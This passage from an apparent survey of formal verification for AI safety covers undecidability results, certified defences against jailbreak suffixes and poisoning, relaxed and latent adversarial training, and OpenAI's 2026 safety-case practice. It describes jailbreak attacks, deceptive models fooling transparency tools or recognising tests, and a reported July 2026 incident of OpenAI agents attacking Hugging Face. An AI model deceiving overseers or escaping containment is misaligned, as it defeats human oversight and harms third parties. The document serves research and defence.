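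The exchange weakened the objection about cost but not the one about specification. A random network satisfies the poisoning rule because its output is meaningless. People can see this without a formal definition of "help", but a verifier needs one.

### Does undecidability make safety unprovable?

Some researchers argue that even a perfect specification would not be enough. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) claim in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that even if people could write precise, fully reliable rules for preventing harm, nobody could guarantee the containment of a superintelligent machine, meaning one far more intelligent than any human.

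The argument starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result to harm:

1. Suppose that a checker could always determine correctly whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
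3. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops.
4. The checker could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

Rice's theorem (1953) generalises the point. If some programs behave in a certain way and others do not, no procedure can sort all programs correctly into the two groups. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) presents the impossibility of containing a superintelligence as a corollary of this theorem.

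All of these results concern procedures that must work for arbitrary programs. Developers who want to release one system need a proof about only that system, and they can design the system to make the proof easier. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, draws an analogy with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable, and engineers have formally verified far more complicated software, including an operating system.

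Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, and that its input includes the state of the world. In their view, formal verification works only for restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains, and a machine that tackles problems like epidemics and climate change cannot be restricted in this way. CSER answers that these problems are not arbitrary either, and that engineers could build a very capable system that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

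A system that can run any program can still be proved harmless. If the program in step 2 printed "done" instead of doing harm, it could still run any T in isolation, but it would be harmless whether or not T stopped. Proofs can rely on limits on what a system may do with the results of its computations. Developers can also stop every subroutine after a million steps, so that a checker can find out what it does by running it.

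The theorem also does not rule out a verifier that sometimes returns "unknown". Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some strategy blocks it when it would do harm and lets it act otherwise, which requires correct verdicts on both harmful and harmless behaviour. Their proof rules out a verifier that is both sound and complete for all programs, but developers can use one that is only sound and refuse to release anything it does not approve.

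Alfonseca and colleagues also use the example of busy beavers, which are very small programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. The record holder in 2016 among machines with five states stopped after 47,176,870 steps. Nobody knew whether another machine could beat it, because about 40 others seemed to run forever but nobody had proved that they did. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge confirmed the record with a computer-checked proof. Whether a program stops is undecidable in general, but people have settled the question for every machine with five states.

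Trained networks are in one respect easier to reason about than arbitrary programs, because most perform a fixed number of operations on each input and so always stop. If the length of the input is limited, the number of possible inputs is also finite. A language model that accepts 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs. Any property that a program can check is therefore decidable by running the model on every input, although no physical computer could finish. Reluplex also always finishes on ReLU networks, even though it treats the inputs as real numbers.

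Undecidability can return when a system has unlimited memory. Bollig's result about recurrent networks concerns sequences of any length, and an assistant that writes notes to unlimited storage and reads them back might have the same problem. Limiting storage and running time makes the question decidable again. CSER cautions that this does not make advanced systems predictable in practice, because they can be very complex and have unintended consequences.

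*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves a limit that holds even for systems that may answer "don't know". Let A be a system that judges whether programs always stop and is never wrong when it gives a verdict. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G that takes as input a program P and a record of A's work on P. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always stops, G runs P on this same input and returns a result different from P's. Otherwise, G stops immediately.

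G always stops, because it only runs programs that A has correctly approved. But A can never approve G. If A did, someone could give G its own code together with the record of that approval, and G would have to return a result different from the one it returns. A must therefore return "don't know", even though anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove in a few lines that G stops.

Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that no system can be accurate, trusted to be accurate, and able to solve every problem that humans can provably solve. They extend the result to a general class of program properties, including some relevant to safety. The result matters less to developers who want to certify a particular assistant, because G is built only to defeat A and developers have no reason to release it. Panigrahy and Sharan treat the difficulty of formally stating safety objectives for complex tasks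 as a separate challenge from the limits they prove.

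## What has been proved about language models?

Researchers have proved results about language models with up to 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as the largest network in VNN-COMP. They reached this size mostly by running the model and reasoning about its inputs and outputs, instead of bounding every layer as CROWN does. They prove properties much narrower than acceptability, and many of the proofs cover a single prompt, or a filter around the model instead of the model itself.

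### Why text is harder than images

A language model receives a sequence of tokens and calculates a probability for every possible next token. To write a reply, a program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. It repeats these steps until it picks an end marker.

Local robustness suits images because tiny changes to the pixels do not alter what a picture shows. Text has no equally small changes. Raising a dose from 5 to 50 milligrams or inserting the word "not" changes very few tokens but can greatly change the meaning, while two sentences can mean the same thing without sharing a word. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and a verifier can consider all small changes to those numbers. But almost none of the altered lists correspond to a real token, and a range of changes wide enough to include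 a synonym may also include a word with the opposite meaning. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) say that it is still an open problem to define a set of similar texts that is both meaningful and tractable to verify.

Attackers also have no reason to keep their changes small. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) discusses an automated attack that adds about 20 tokens of gibberish to a harmful request. Any human reader would notice the addition, but the attack succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5.

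The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can check them all. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a sound verifier that can only query a model must, in the worst case, try every input in the set being checked. A practical proof therefore needs a set of inputs with structure it can exploit.

In 2019, Jia and colleagues used interval bounds to train text classifiers that are provably robust to every combination of substitutions from a fixed list of similar words. If each word of a 20-word sentence has five permitted alternatives, one proof covers about 4 × 10¹⁵ sentences. A year later, Shi and colleagues extended linear bounds to small versions of the transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. In both studies, the networks only classified text, for example by whether a review was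 positive, and did not generate any.

### Additions to a prompt

Kumar and colleagues considered a change that attackers actually make, which is adding tokens. Their procedure, erase-and-check, decides whether a prompt may reach the model. The simplest version handles additions at the end:

1. Apply a safety filter to the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and apply the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
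3. Reject the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

Suppose the filter flags a request for help with a poisoning, and an attacker appends 20 tokens to disguise it. If d is at least 20, the procedure at some point erases exactly those tokens and applies the filter to the original request. This argument is the whole proof, and it holds for any filter and every suffix of up to d tokens, including ones nobody has tried.

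When Kumar and colleagues used Llama 2, a language model from Meta, as the filter, it flagged 92% of the harmful prompts in a standard test set. The procedure therefore rejects 92% of those prompts whatever suffix an attacker adds. A smaller classifier trained for this purpose flagged all of them. The certificate doesn't cover requests that the filter misses in their plain form, or requests that an attacker rewords instead of adding to. A filter that flagged everything would also have a perfect certificate, so the researchers had to test harmless prompts separately. When erasing up to 20 tokens, the procedure accepted 97% of the harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with the classifier.

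The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens, up to 20 of them added by the attacker, the procedure needs 21 checks if the added tokens are all at the end, and about 1,800 if they form a single block anywhere in the prompt. If the attacker can scatter them, the procedure has to check every way of erasing up to 20 tokens, which gives more than 5 × 10²⁰ versions.

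Other defences apply randomized smoothing to text. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses it to certify language models against synonym substitutions. SmoothLLM uses it against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Its certificate assumes that changing a certain number of characters always disables an attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) instead assumes a probability that the changes disable the attack, and derives its bounds from data. This is more realistic, but it makes the certificate depend on the attacks that people have measured.

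An attacker might also tamper with the training data. One defence for classifiers trains many models on separate parts of the data and lets them vote. Each altered example affects only one model, so at worst it moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up. A lead of 2k + 1 votes therefore survives k alterations. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) explains why this argument fails for generated text. The guarantee for each token's vote holds only if all earlier tokens stay the same, but an attacker who changes one of them changes the input to every later vote. The paper's certificates are meant to account for this, but they do not cover hostile prompts.

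### A bound for every prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, obtained a guarantee that holds for all prompts. They wanted a chatbot to stay on its topic even under attack. In their method, VALID, a capable general model L writes a candidate reply. A much smaller guide model G, trained only on text about the permitted topic, then calculates how probable that reply is without seeing the prompt. VALID accepts a reply y of N tokens to a prompt x only if

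L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y),

where L(y | x) is the probability that L gives this reply to x, and a smaller k makes the test stricter. After T rejected candidates, VALID declines to answer.

In any one attempt, the system returns y with probability L(y | x) if y passes the test, and never returns it otherwise. Either way, the probability is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). With T attempts, the probability of returning y is at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y). This bound does not depend on x, so it holds for every prompt.

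In a small example adapted from the paper, L gives each token of a ten-token reply a probability of 0.1. G gives each token 0.05 if the reply is on topic and 0.01 if it is not. With k = 2, a reply passes if L's probability is at most 4 times G's per token. The on-topic reply passes because the ratio is 2, and the off-topic reply fails because the ratio is 10. With one attempt, no prompt can raise the probability of that off-topic reply above (4 × 0.01)¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴.

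Emde and colleagues tested VALID on a medical assistant, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a guide with 184 million. When they set k so that VALID rejected 10% of the on-topic replies, 95% of the off-topic test replies had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. Stricter guarantees lowered the assistant's score on a medical benchmark. The unfiltered model scored 73.4%. When only correct answers that passed VALID counted, the score was 66.7% with a bound of 10⁻⁵ on every off-topic test reply, and 47.7% with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰.

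Each bound applies to one exact reply, and the chance of receiving some forbidden reply could be as large as the sum of all the bounds. If 10¹⁴ replies each had a bound of 10⁻¹⁴, the sum would be 1, which guarantees nothing. Nobody can list every forbidden reply, so Emde and colleagues certify a finite sample of them.

The guide also scores a reply without its question. A tax chatbot with VALID might therefore answer "Once a year" both when asked how often to file a tax return, where it is sensible, and when asked how often to shower, where it is bad advice. Emde and colleagues add that the guide may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so VALID can keep a model from discussing other topics but probably cannot align it.

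*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that if no algorithm can decide which outputs a policy permits, every filter that blocks all the forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. Limiting the length of outputs removes this obstacle in principle.

### All the replies to one prompt

Once developers publish a model's weights, anyone can run the model without filters. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines the model itself. For one prompt, its verifier calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model's reply passes a given check. The check can be any program that reads the reply and always gives the same verdict on the same reply.

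The BEAVER paper illustrates its method with a toy model that answers a request to list files by writing a computer command. A reply fails the check if it would delete files or do one of a few other dangerous things. BEAVER explores the tree of possible replies, starting with the most probable branch. The first run of the model gives a probability of 60% to replies that start with the listing command and 12% to replies that start with the deletion command. After eight runs, BEAVER has found acceptable replies with a total probability of 58% and a failing reply with a probability of 9%. The other 33% is unexplored, so the probability of an acceptable reply must lie between 58% and 91%. The method is a form of branch and bound that branches on partial replies instead of the modes of neurons.

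Wadhwa and colleagues ran BEAVER on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They checked for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text, with 300 prompts per task and replies of at most 16 or 32 tokens. On the code and toxicity tasks, each prompt took about two minutes. They called a prompt safe if the model had at least a 90% chance of giving an acceptable reply, and risky otherwise. A "safe" prompt may therefore still lead to an unacceptable reply one time in ten. On the toxicity task, BEAVER proved 142 prompts safe and 54 risky for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, and left 104 undecided. For Llama-3.3-70B, it proved one prompt safe and 279 risky.

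BEAVER finds failures more efficiently than random sampling, which wastes effort whenever it draws a reply it has already seen. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sound verifier based on sampling. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also considers one fixed prompt, but computes only a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply, so it can prove a prompt dangerous but not safe.

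BEAVER's proofs cover one prompt at a time. For claims about larger sets, Wadhwa and colleagues draw prompts at random and apply ordinary statistics to the results. In the privacy task, they combined requests with hostile instructions. They concluded with 95% confidence that, for every model tested, at least 42% of these combinations had a more than 10% chance of producing an address from a public collection of emails. This is strong evidence of a problem, but when all the sampled prompts turn out safe, others in the set may still be unsafe, as with any test that finds no failures.

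The number of possible replies also grows exponentially with their length. Many current models first write a chain of reasoning that is too long for BEAVER to explore, so Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and verified only the answers that could follow it. In the code task, they selected chains whose draft code passed the check. Of these chains, 22% led to a risky distribution of final answers for one model and 49% for another. A check of the reasoning alone would have missed these failures. In all of these experiments, BEAVER left the least probable replies unexplored. Its bounds already allow for anything those replies might contain, and exploring further would tighten the bounds but require more runs of the model.

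### The last layer of a toxicity classifier

Kezins and colleagues looked for a usable specification inside the network. They built three classifiers for toxic text from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each classifier turns a text into a long list of numbers, which a final layer combines into a score between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the text if the score is above a threshold. They ran 10,000 known harmful prompts through each classifier, recorded the resulting lists, and drew a tightly fitting box (a hyper-rectangle) around them. They then asked whether every point in the box scores above the threshold.

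The final layer applies an order-preserving function to a weighted sum, so the lowest score is at one corner of the box of possible inputs, and interval bounds find that score exactly.

All three boxes contained points that score below the threshold. Kezins and colleagues also grouped the prompts into clusters and drew a smaller box around each cluster, but every classifier still failed. They could not turn any failure point back into a prompt, because the numbers that make up a point are a compressed summary of an entire text.

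Perhaps no text can produce these points. The worst corner combines hundreds or thousands of extreme values, and possibly no single prompt has them all. The crude bound on Bollig's second network was loose for the same reason. The box also contains infinitely many points, and texts of limited length can produce only finitely many of them. So a failure point alone does not show that a harmful prompt can get past the classifier.

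Better evidence comes from the prompts that Kezins and colleagues used to draw the boxes. Some of these real texts score far below the thresholds, so the classifiers do have real failures. The lowest score from the Llama classifier was 0.003, against a threshold of 0.80. However, a single box around all 10,000 prompts includes the ones that fail, so the verifier could not have returned any other answer. Running the classifier on the same prompts reveals the problem without a proof. The Llama classifier had earlier flagged all 100 harmful prompts in a test, but by the rule of three it could still miss up to about 3% of such prompts.

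Even a successful proof would have covered little. The single box for the Llama classifier contained 23% of the held-out harmful prompts, and the smaller boxes contained at most 28%. The proof would also have applied only to the last layer, so it would not have established which texts end up inside the box.

Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with bell-shaped probability distributions fitted to the same points. Between 55% and 100% of the fitted distribution scored high enough, depending on the classifier and the threshold. These percentages measure the fitted distribution, and the classifiers could catch a quite different share of actual harmful texts.

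### Language models as finite-state systems

Engineers have long verified hardware and software by describing them as systems that move between a finite number of states. Agarwal and colleagues want to convert language models into weighted automata, which are machines of this kind. A weighted automaton assigns a number to a text by multiplying the weights of the transitions along each path that reads the text, then adding the products. Established algorithms can compare and check such machines.

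Their conversion starts from a simplified transformer with one layer of attention, which computes a weighted average over the earlier tokens. For a given last token, a recurrent network can compute the same average one token at a time by storing the running average and total weight. (The paper's formula divides by the total weight one time too many, but removing the extra division fixes it.) The conversion then fills a table with the network's outputs for every combination of a beginning and an ending up to some length, and derives an automaton from the table.

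With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even a table limited to two-token beginnings and endings has 2.5 billion rows and as many columns, or about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the table's growth has kept them from trying the method on real transformers, so the connection they found is still theoretical and they have not yet verified a language model.

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) makes the problem manageable by restricting the prompts. It uses language models as controllers in small simulated tasks. A template turns each situation into a prompt, and the language model responds with an action. The verification tool works out which situations can follow and repeats the process until no new ones appear. Storm, a standard model checker, then calculates the exact probability of an unsafe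 outcome.

In one task, an agent crosses a frozen lake of 4 by 4 squares, four of which are holes. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side or the other. One safe square has a hole to its left and another to its right. If the agent tries to move up or down from there, it has a two-thirds chance of falling in. If it heads straight for one of the holes, the chance is only one third, because it usually slips to the side and misses the hole. The model checker adds up these risks over every possible route. Because the lake has only 16 squares, the checker can give the language model every possible prompt.

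The check is exhaustive within this small world and works for a network of any size or design. The model must always give the same answer to the same prompt, so Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed. The model also has no memory of earlier steps. Even a slight rewording of the template would require a new check, because the model might respond differently. In their experiments, the language models generally did worse than controllers trained specifically for these tasks.

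### How close the results come to acceptability

The table compares the main results with Christiano's goal of a model that never behaves unacceptably on any input.

| System | Inputs covered | Property proved | Distance from "never behaves unacceptably" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check filter (Kumar and colleagues) | Harmful prompts that the filter recognises, with up to d added tokens | The filter rejects the prompt | Omits reworded requests and everything the model writes |
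| Medical chatbot with VALID (Emde and colleagues) | Every prompt | Each sampled off-topic reply has a probability below a fixed bound | Omits other off-topic replies and bad medical advice |
| Five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters (Wadhwa and colleagues) | One prompt at a time | Bounds on the probability that a short reply passes a check | Omits other prompts and longer replies; "safe" allows up to 10% failures |
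| Last layer of three toxicity classifiers (Kezins and colleagues) | Internal points in boxes around known harmful prompts | Some of these points escape detection | Refutes a guarantee for the boxes; most failure points may match no text |
| One-layer transformer (Agarwal and colleagues) | Texts up to a chosen length | A weighted automaton can approximate the model | Proves no safety property; untried on real models |
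| Language models as controllers (Gross and colleagues) | Every reachable situation in a small simulated task | The exact probability of an unsafe outcome | Omits all other prompts, varying answers and the real world |

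## What did alignment agendas use instead?

The proofs about large language models date from 2023 or later, when alignment researchers had already been working on other methods for years. The few who had explained their doubts about verification, including Christiano, Shah, and Kohli and colleagues, cited problems with specification and scale. These problems are reasons to expect difficulty, but they do not show that verification cannot work. Other researchers left verification out of their plans without explaining why, which is even weaker evidence against it.

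### Describing a failure instead of producing it

Ordinary adversarial training needs an input that triggers the failure, and in Christiano's RSA-2048 example nobody can produce one. He proposed relaxing the adversary's task by letting it describe an input instead of writing one down, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". He called such a description a pseudo-input. For the approach to work, he required that it still be easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and that the adversary can easily find a pseudo-input on which the model fails, if one exists.

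Broad descriptions help with the second condition but can ruin the first. No model could pass a test on "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because the description already assumes the failure. Christiano's version therefore restricts which descriptions count. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger replaces this restriction with a probability, so that far-fetched situations carry little weight. The amplified model, which is a person consulting copies of the model M, acts as both adversary and overseer:

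1. As adversary, it describes a situation α in which M seems likely to behave unacceptably.
2. As overseer, it estimates the probability that an input in deployment fits α.
3. It estimates the probability that M behaves unacceptably on an input that fits α.
4. Training then adjusts M to reduce the product of the two estimates, alongside its ordinary objective.

With x standing for an input that M meets in deployment, the penalty is

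P(x fits α) × P(M behaves unacceptably on x, given that x fits α).

Suppose that M manages a company's payments, and the adversary describes "an invoice from a supplier that the auditors never check". If one input in 10,000 fits this description and M would misuse 5% of those inputs, the penalty is 5 in a million. If the adversary instead describes an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048, M might misuse 100% of the inputs that fit, but only one in a billion might fit, so the penalty would be one in a billion. The adversary should choose the invoice because its penalty is larger.

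Some of these questions concern settled mathematical facts, for which probabilities are not well defined in general. Hubinger suggests asking the overseer for a fair price instead, meaning the break-even price of a contract that pays one dollar if the situation arises and M fails in it, and that is fully refunded if the situation does not arise.

Hubinger uses the largest penalty over all descriptions to approximate the total probability of unacceptable behaviour. Even with perfect estimates, this can only underestimate the total, because it omits every failure that does not fit the chosen description. If M had 100 unrelated failures, each with a probability of one in a million, and each description covered only one, the penalty would be one in a million but the true risk would be about 100 in a million. A low penalty therefore does not certify that the total risk is low. A verifier's relaxation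 errs in the opposite direction, because its bounds allow for failures that cannot occur.

The adversary could avoid this error with a description that covers everything, such as "any input on which M behaves unacceptably". But Hubinger notes that the work of working out the total risk has to be done somewhere, and this description leaves all of it to the overseer.

He also considers using a theorem prover as the adversary. It would prove that, if a described situation is possible, there is an input on which M behaves unacceptably. Verification instead tries to prove that M is safe.

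### Why the plan depends on transparency

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* lists four conditions that the overseer, the adversary and the available models must meet, given some tolerable level of risk ε:

1. If the overseer puts a model's risk below ε, the risk really is below ε.
2. If a model's risk is above ε, some description would convince the overseer of this.
3. The adversary can find such a description without too much difficulty.
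4. Developers can find, without too much difficulty, a model that the overseer confidently places below ε.

Caution helps a lot in meeting the second and third conditions. The overseer doesn't need to be certain that a bad model is bad, as long as the model can't convince the overseer that it is good. An overseer that stays unsure about every model until it understands how the model works will reject an opaque model by default. A sound verifier provides the same protection when it returns "unknown".

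The fourth condition requires a model that is acceptable, can demonstrate this to the overseer, and is still competitive, meaning not much weaker or more expensive than a model trained without the check. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition. Caution doesn't help meet it, because an overseer that distrusts everything would never approve a model. Even a well-meaning model that does its best to be understood might be too complicated for the overseer to follow.

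Hubinger therefore concluded that the proposal mostly succeeds if transparency does and has little chance otherwise. The overseer would need to find out what M knows about the world, which factors drive its decisions, and what objective it pursues if it searches for plans. It would also need to predict what M would do in situations that nobody can create. Hubinger summed up the requirement as knowing more about M than M does. He expected developers to need some combination of inspecting the trained network, rewarding transparency during training, and choosing an architecture that is easier to understand. He thought that even a guarantee limited to average behaviour would require looking inside the model.

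The fourth condition closely resembles Christiano's hope for capable networks that are easy to verify. However, Hubinger's overseer can judge for itself what is acceptable, whereas a verifier needs a formal specification. This removes the need to define deception mathematically, but the overseer's judgement must be good enough to replace the definition. Hubinger assumes that the line between acceptable and unacceptable actions is clear enough for a model to learn.

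### Eleven proposals without formal verification

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares plans for training advanced systems with machine learning. Each plan pairs a way of training a model with a way of catching dangerous behaviour. The paper evaluates whether each plan's training objective is good, whether the trained model would really pursue that objective, and whether the method and the resulting system could compete with less careful alternatives.

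| What developers train | How they look for dangerous behaviour |
|---|---|
| An agent in an environment that rewards honesty and cooperation | Transparency tools and adversarial training, applied to the finished model |
| A model that imitates a person consulting copies of it | Inspection at intervals by an amplified overseer |
| The same | Relaxed adversarial training |
| A model that seeks the approval of such a person | Relaxed adversarial training |
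| A predictive model that people study for its knowledge | Transparency tools, to check that it only predicts and does not search for plans |
| A model that works only on science, engineering and mathematics | Transparency tools, to check that it considers nothing else |
| An agent for one domain, with rewards learned from human feedback | Transparency tools, and a halt in unfamiliar situations |
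| A general agent with rewards learned from an amplified overseer | Relaxed adversarial training |
| Two copies of a model that debate in front of a human judge | Transparency tools, which each debater uses on the other |
| An imitating model that also helps a person to earn rewards in some environment | Relaxed adversarial training |
| An imitating model that also explains a separate agent, which developers later discard | Relaxed adversarial training |

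Five of the plans use relaxed adversarial training, and the other six use transparency tools. None uses formal verification, which Hubinger does not discuss in the paper. He uses the word "verification" only informally, mostly for checking that a model is myopic. A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what a person would say, and ignores the output's later consequences. Hubinger hoped myopia would rule out deception and be easier to check for than deception. Christiano had similarly hoped to find an easy property that was still worth proving, but nobody had defined myopia in a form a verifier could use.

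Hubinger doesn't explain why he omits formal verification or argue against it. He says that his list is incomplete and that he chose particular versions of each approach. The paper is good evidence of what he and his colleagues were focusing on by 2020.

He had serious doubts about the methods he did include. He thought people inspecting a finished model with transparency tools might notice that it had learned a slightly wrong goal, but would probably miss a deceptive model that was actively trying to fool the tools. Relaxed adversarial training discourages deception throughout training, so it might prevent deception from developing, but it could also produce a model whose internals merely look acceptable to the overseer. In the debate plan, the debaters need to practise catching deception, which seems to require deceptive models to practise on.

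One likely reason to prefer these methods anyway is that developers can try adversarial training on a network of almost any size, and a person can judge the results without a formal specification.

### An experiment with injuries in stories

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried ordinary adversarial training in 2022. Ziegler and colleagues gave a language model three sentences from a story and asked it for a fourth that did not introduce an injury. Injuries stood in for catastrophes. The team worked mainly on a classifier that rejected any proposed sentence that might contain an injury.

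The first version of the classifier learned mostly from random examples, with some extra examples of injuries. Over several months, the researchers attacked it in three ways and added the failures to its training data. Some contractors wrote examples meant to fool it unaided, a program paraphrased existing examples, and other contractors used a rewriting tool that suggested word substitutions. The attackers could write any continuation, including ones the language model would hardly ever produce, which made attacks easier to find. This freedom also suited the researchers' longer-term concern that a deceptive model might behave very differently in rare situations.

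| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of random cases in which an injury gets through | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| Time for a contractor with tools to find a failure | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Most of the improvement on random cases came before any adversarial training. About 2.5% of the original data contained injuries, and the first classifier reduced this to 0.003%, partly because its threshold was strict enough to reject more than half of all proposed sentences. This barely affected quality, since raters preferred the unfiltered sentences only about 51% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

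The further drop to 0.002% meant one fewer failure in a test set of 100,000 cases, and the uncertainty was large. There was no sign that adversarial training had made the classifier worse on ordinary stories.

Deliberate attacks are the better measure of progress towards a worst-case guarantee, and the time attackers needed to find a failure only doubled. Encouragingly, later classifiers resisted most of the attacks designed for earlier ones, while most attacks designed for later classifiers also worked on earlier ones, so training seemed to fix weaknesses without creating many new ones.

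The experiment also shows how easily random testing can miss failures. Finding one failure of the first classifier by random sampling would have taken about 30,000 labelled examples and cost about $10,000, whereas a contractor with tools could find one for about $8. The tools account for only part of this difference, because a person deliberately looking for failures does far better than random sampling even without them. In a follow-up comparison, the tools made contractors about twice as fast at finding mild failures.

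The researchers later added a note that their first account had been too positive, given their "somewhat weak results". When a reader objected that attacks now took only twice as much effort, a member of the team agreed there was a long way to go. He attributed the shortfall partly to scale, since 4,900 labels for tool-assisted examples are not many for a classifier with 304 million parameters. He also wanted a more sharply defined task, because the classifier had to understand thousands of ways someone might get hurt.

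The team chose the simplest, best-defined task they could that still needed human judges. No program could reliably detect whether a sentence described an injury, which is why the researchers relied mainly on human attackers and would also have been an obstacle for a verifier.

Ziegler and colleagues did not expect this form of adversarial training to be enough for advanced systems. It requires a concrete input on which the model fails, so it might prevent deception only with luck. They expected much more from relaxed versions of it.

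### Changing activations instead of inputs

Latent adversarial training implements one kind of relaxed adversary. The adversary runs an ordinary training input through the network's first layers and then changes the activations, which are the numbers these layers pass to the rest of the network. It doesn't write or describe an input of its own.

Let h(x) be the activations for an input x, and let δ be the adversary's change, whose size may not exceed ε. For each input, training tries to minimise

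the largest value, over all permitted δ, of the error when the network continues from h(x) + δ.

The procedure alternates between two steps. An adversary uses gradient ascent to find a change that makes the network behave badly, and training then adjusts the weights so that the network behaves well despite the change.

A small example shows why this can reach failures that ordinary training can't. Suppose a network has a neuron z that equals 1 if the input contains the factors of RSA-2048 and 0 otherwise. Let the network's tendency to misbehave be w × z, where the weight w starts at 1, and let training minimise the square of this tendency. The slope of the square with respect to w is 2wz². Since z is 0 on every available input, the slope is also 0, and ordinary training never changes w.

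If the adversary raises z by 1, the slope becomes 2w, and a step of one quarter of the slope halves w. After ten steps, w is below 0.001. Training has nearly removed the bad behaviour without anyone factoring the number or knowing what z responds to.

The result depends heavily on what the adversary is allowed to change. If the network misbehaved only when z exceeded 0.8, an adversary that could add at most 0.5 would never trigger the failure. A larger limit would expose it, but would also allow more activations that no real input could produce. Some of the training would then go toward situations that can't occur, and it might damage useful abilities.

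Latent adversarial training minimises the largest error its search finds, which may be smaller than the true worst error. Certified training has the same structure but minimises a provable upper bound on the worst error. Latent adversarial training avoids computing these bounds, which is a great advantage on large networks, but it produces no certificate.

In Hubinger's version, the adversary describes a situation in words, so the overseer can judge how likely it is. A change to thousands of activations has no such description, and developers may not be able to tell whether any real input would have the same effect. They also still need a measure of error, which for a language model usually means examples of good and bad replies, and choosing those examples raises the specification problem again.

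### What OpenAI relies on in 2026

Developers of the most capable systems have to decide whether to proceed with the evidence they have. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should prepare structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI calls them "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings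 new complexity.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists three technical parts of the guidelines: alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), alignment makes harmful or unauthorised actions less likely, security measures limit what a system can reach, and monitoring helps people notice and respond to worrying behaviour. None of these requires a proof that the model never misbehaves, and containment and monitoring are useful because it might.

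Two of the recommendations that The Indian Express reports address weaknesses that earlier researchers had identified. The first is that developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, as a deceptive model might. The second is that automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning. If they did, training could teach the model to write reasoning that looks harmless, which would make monitors that read it less useful. Hubinger saw the same danger in training a model against its overseer's judgement.

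People decide whether a safety case is good enough. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press report on OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines, a second member of staff writes a dissenting report that looks for gaps in the safety case, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. A verifier's certificate needs no such panel, but a panel can consider whether behaviour is acceptable in the ordinary sense, which no certificate covers. However, if everyone on the panel overlooks the same gap, nothing in the procedure will reveal it.

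OpenAI's experience shows why it does not rely on testing alone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, during which staff observed new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new evaluations from what it had learned, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring before restoring limited access. Christiano had considered this kind of repair after the fact inadequate for powerful systems, but it worked in this case because the failures were recoverable.

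Containment failed too in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) cites this incident as a reason not to rely on containment alone. OpenAI combines several layers of protection. During research, it depends mainly on containment and monitoring because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", but it has to rely more on alignment as a model gains broader access.

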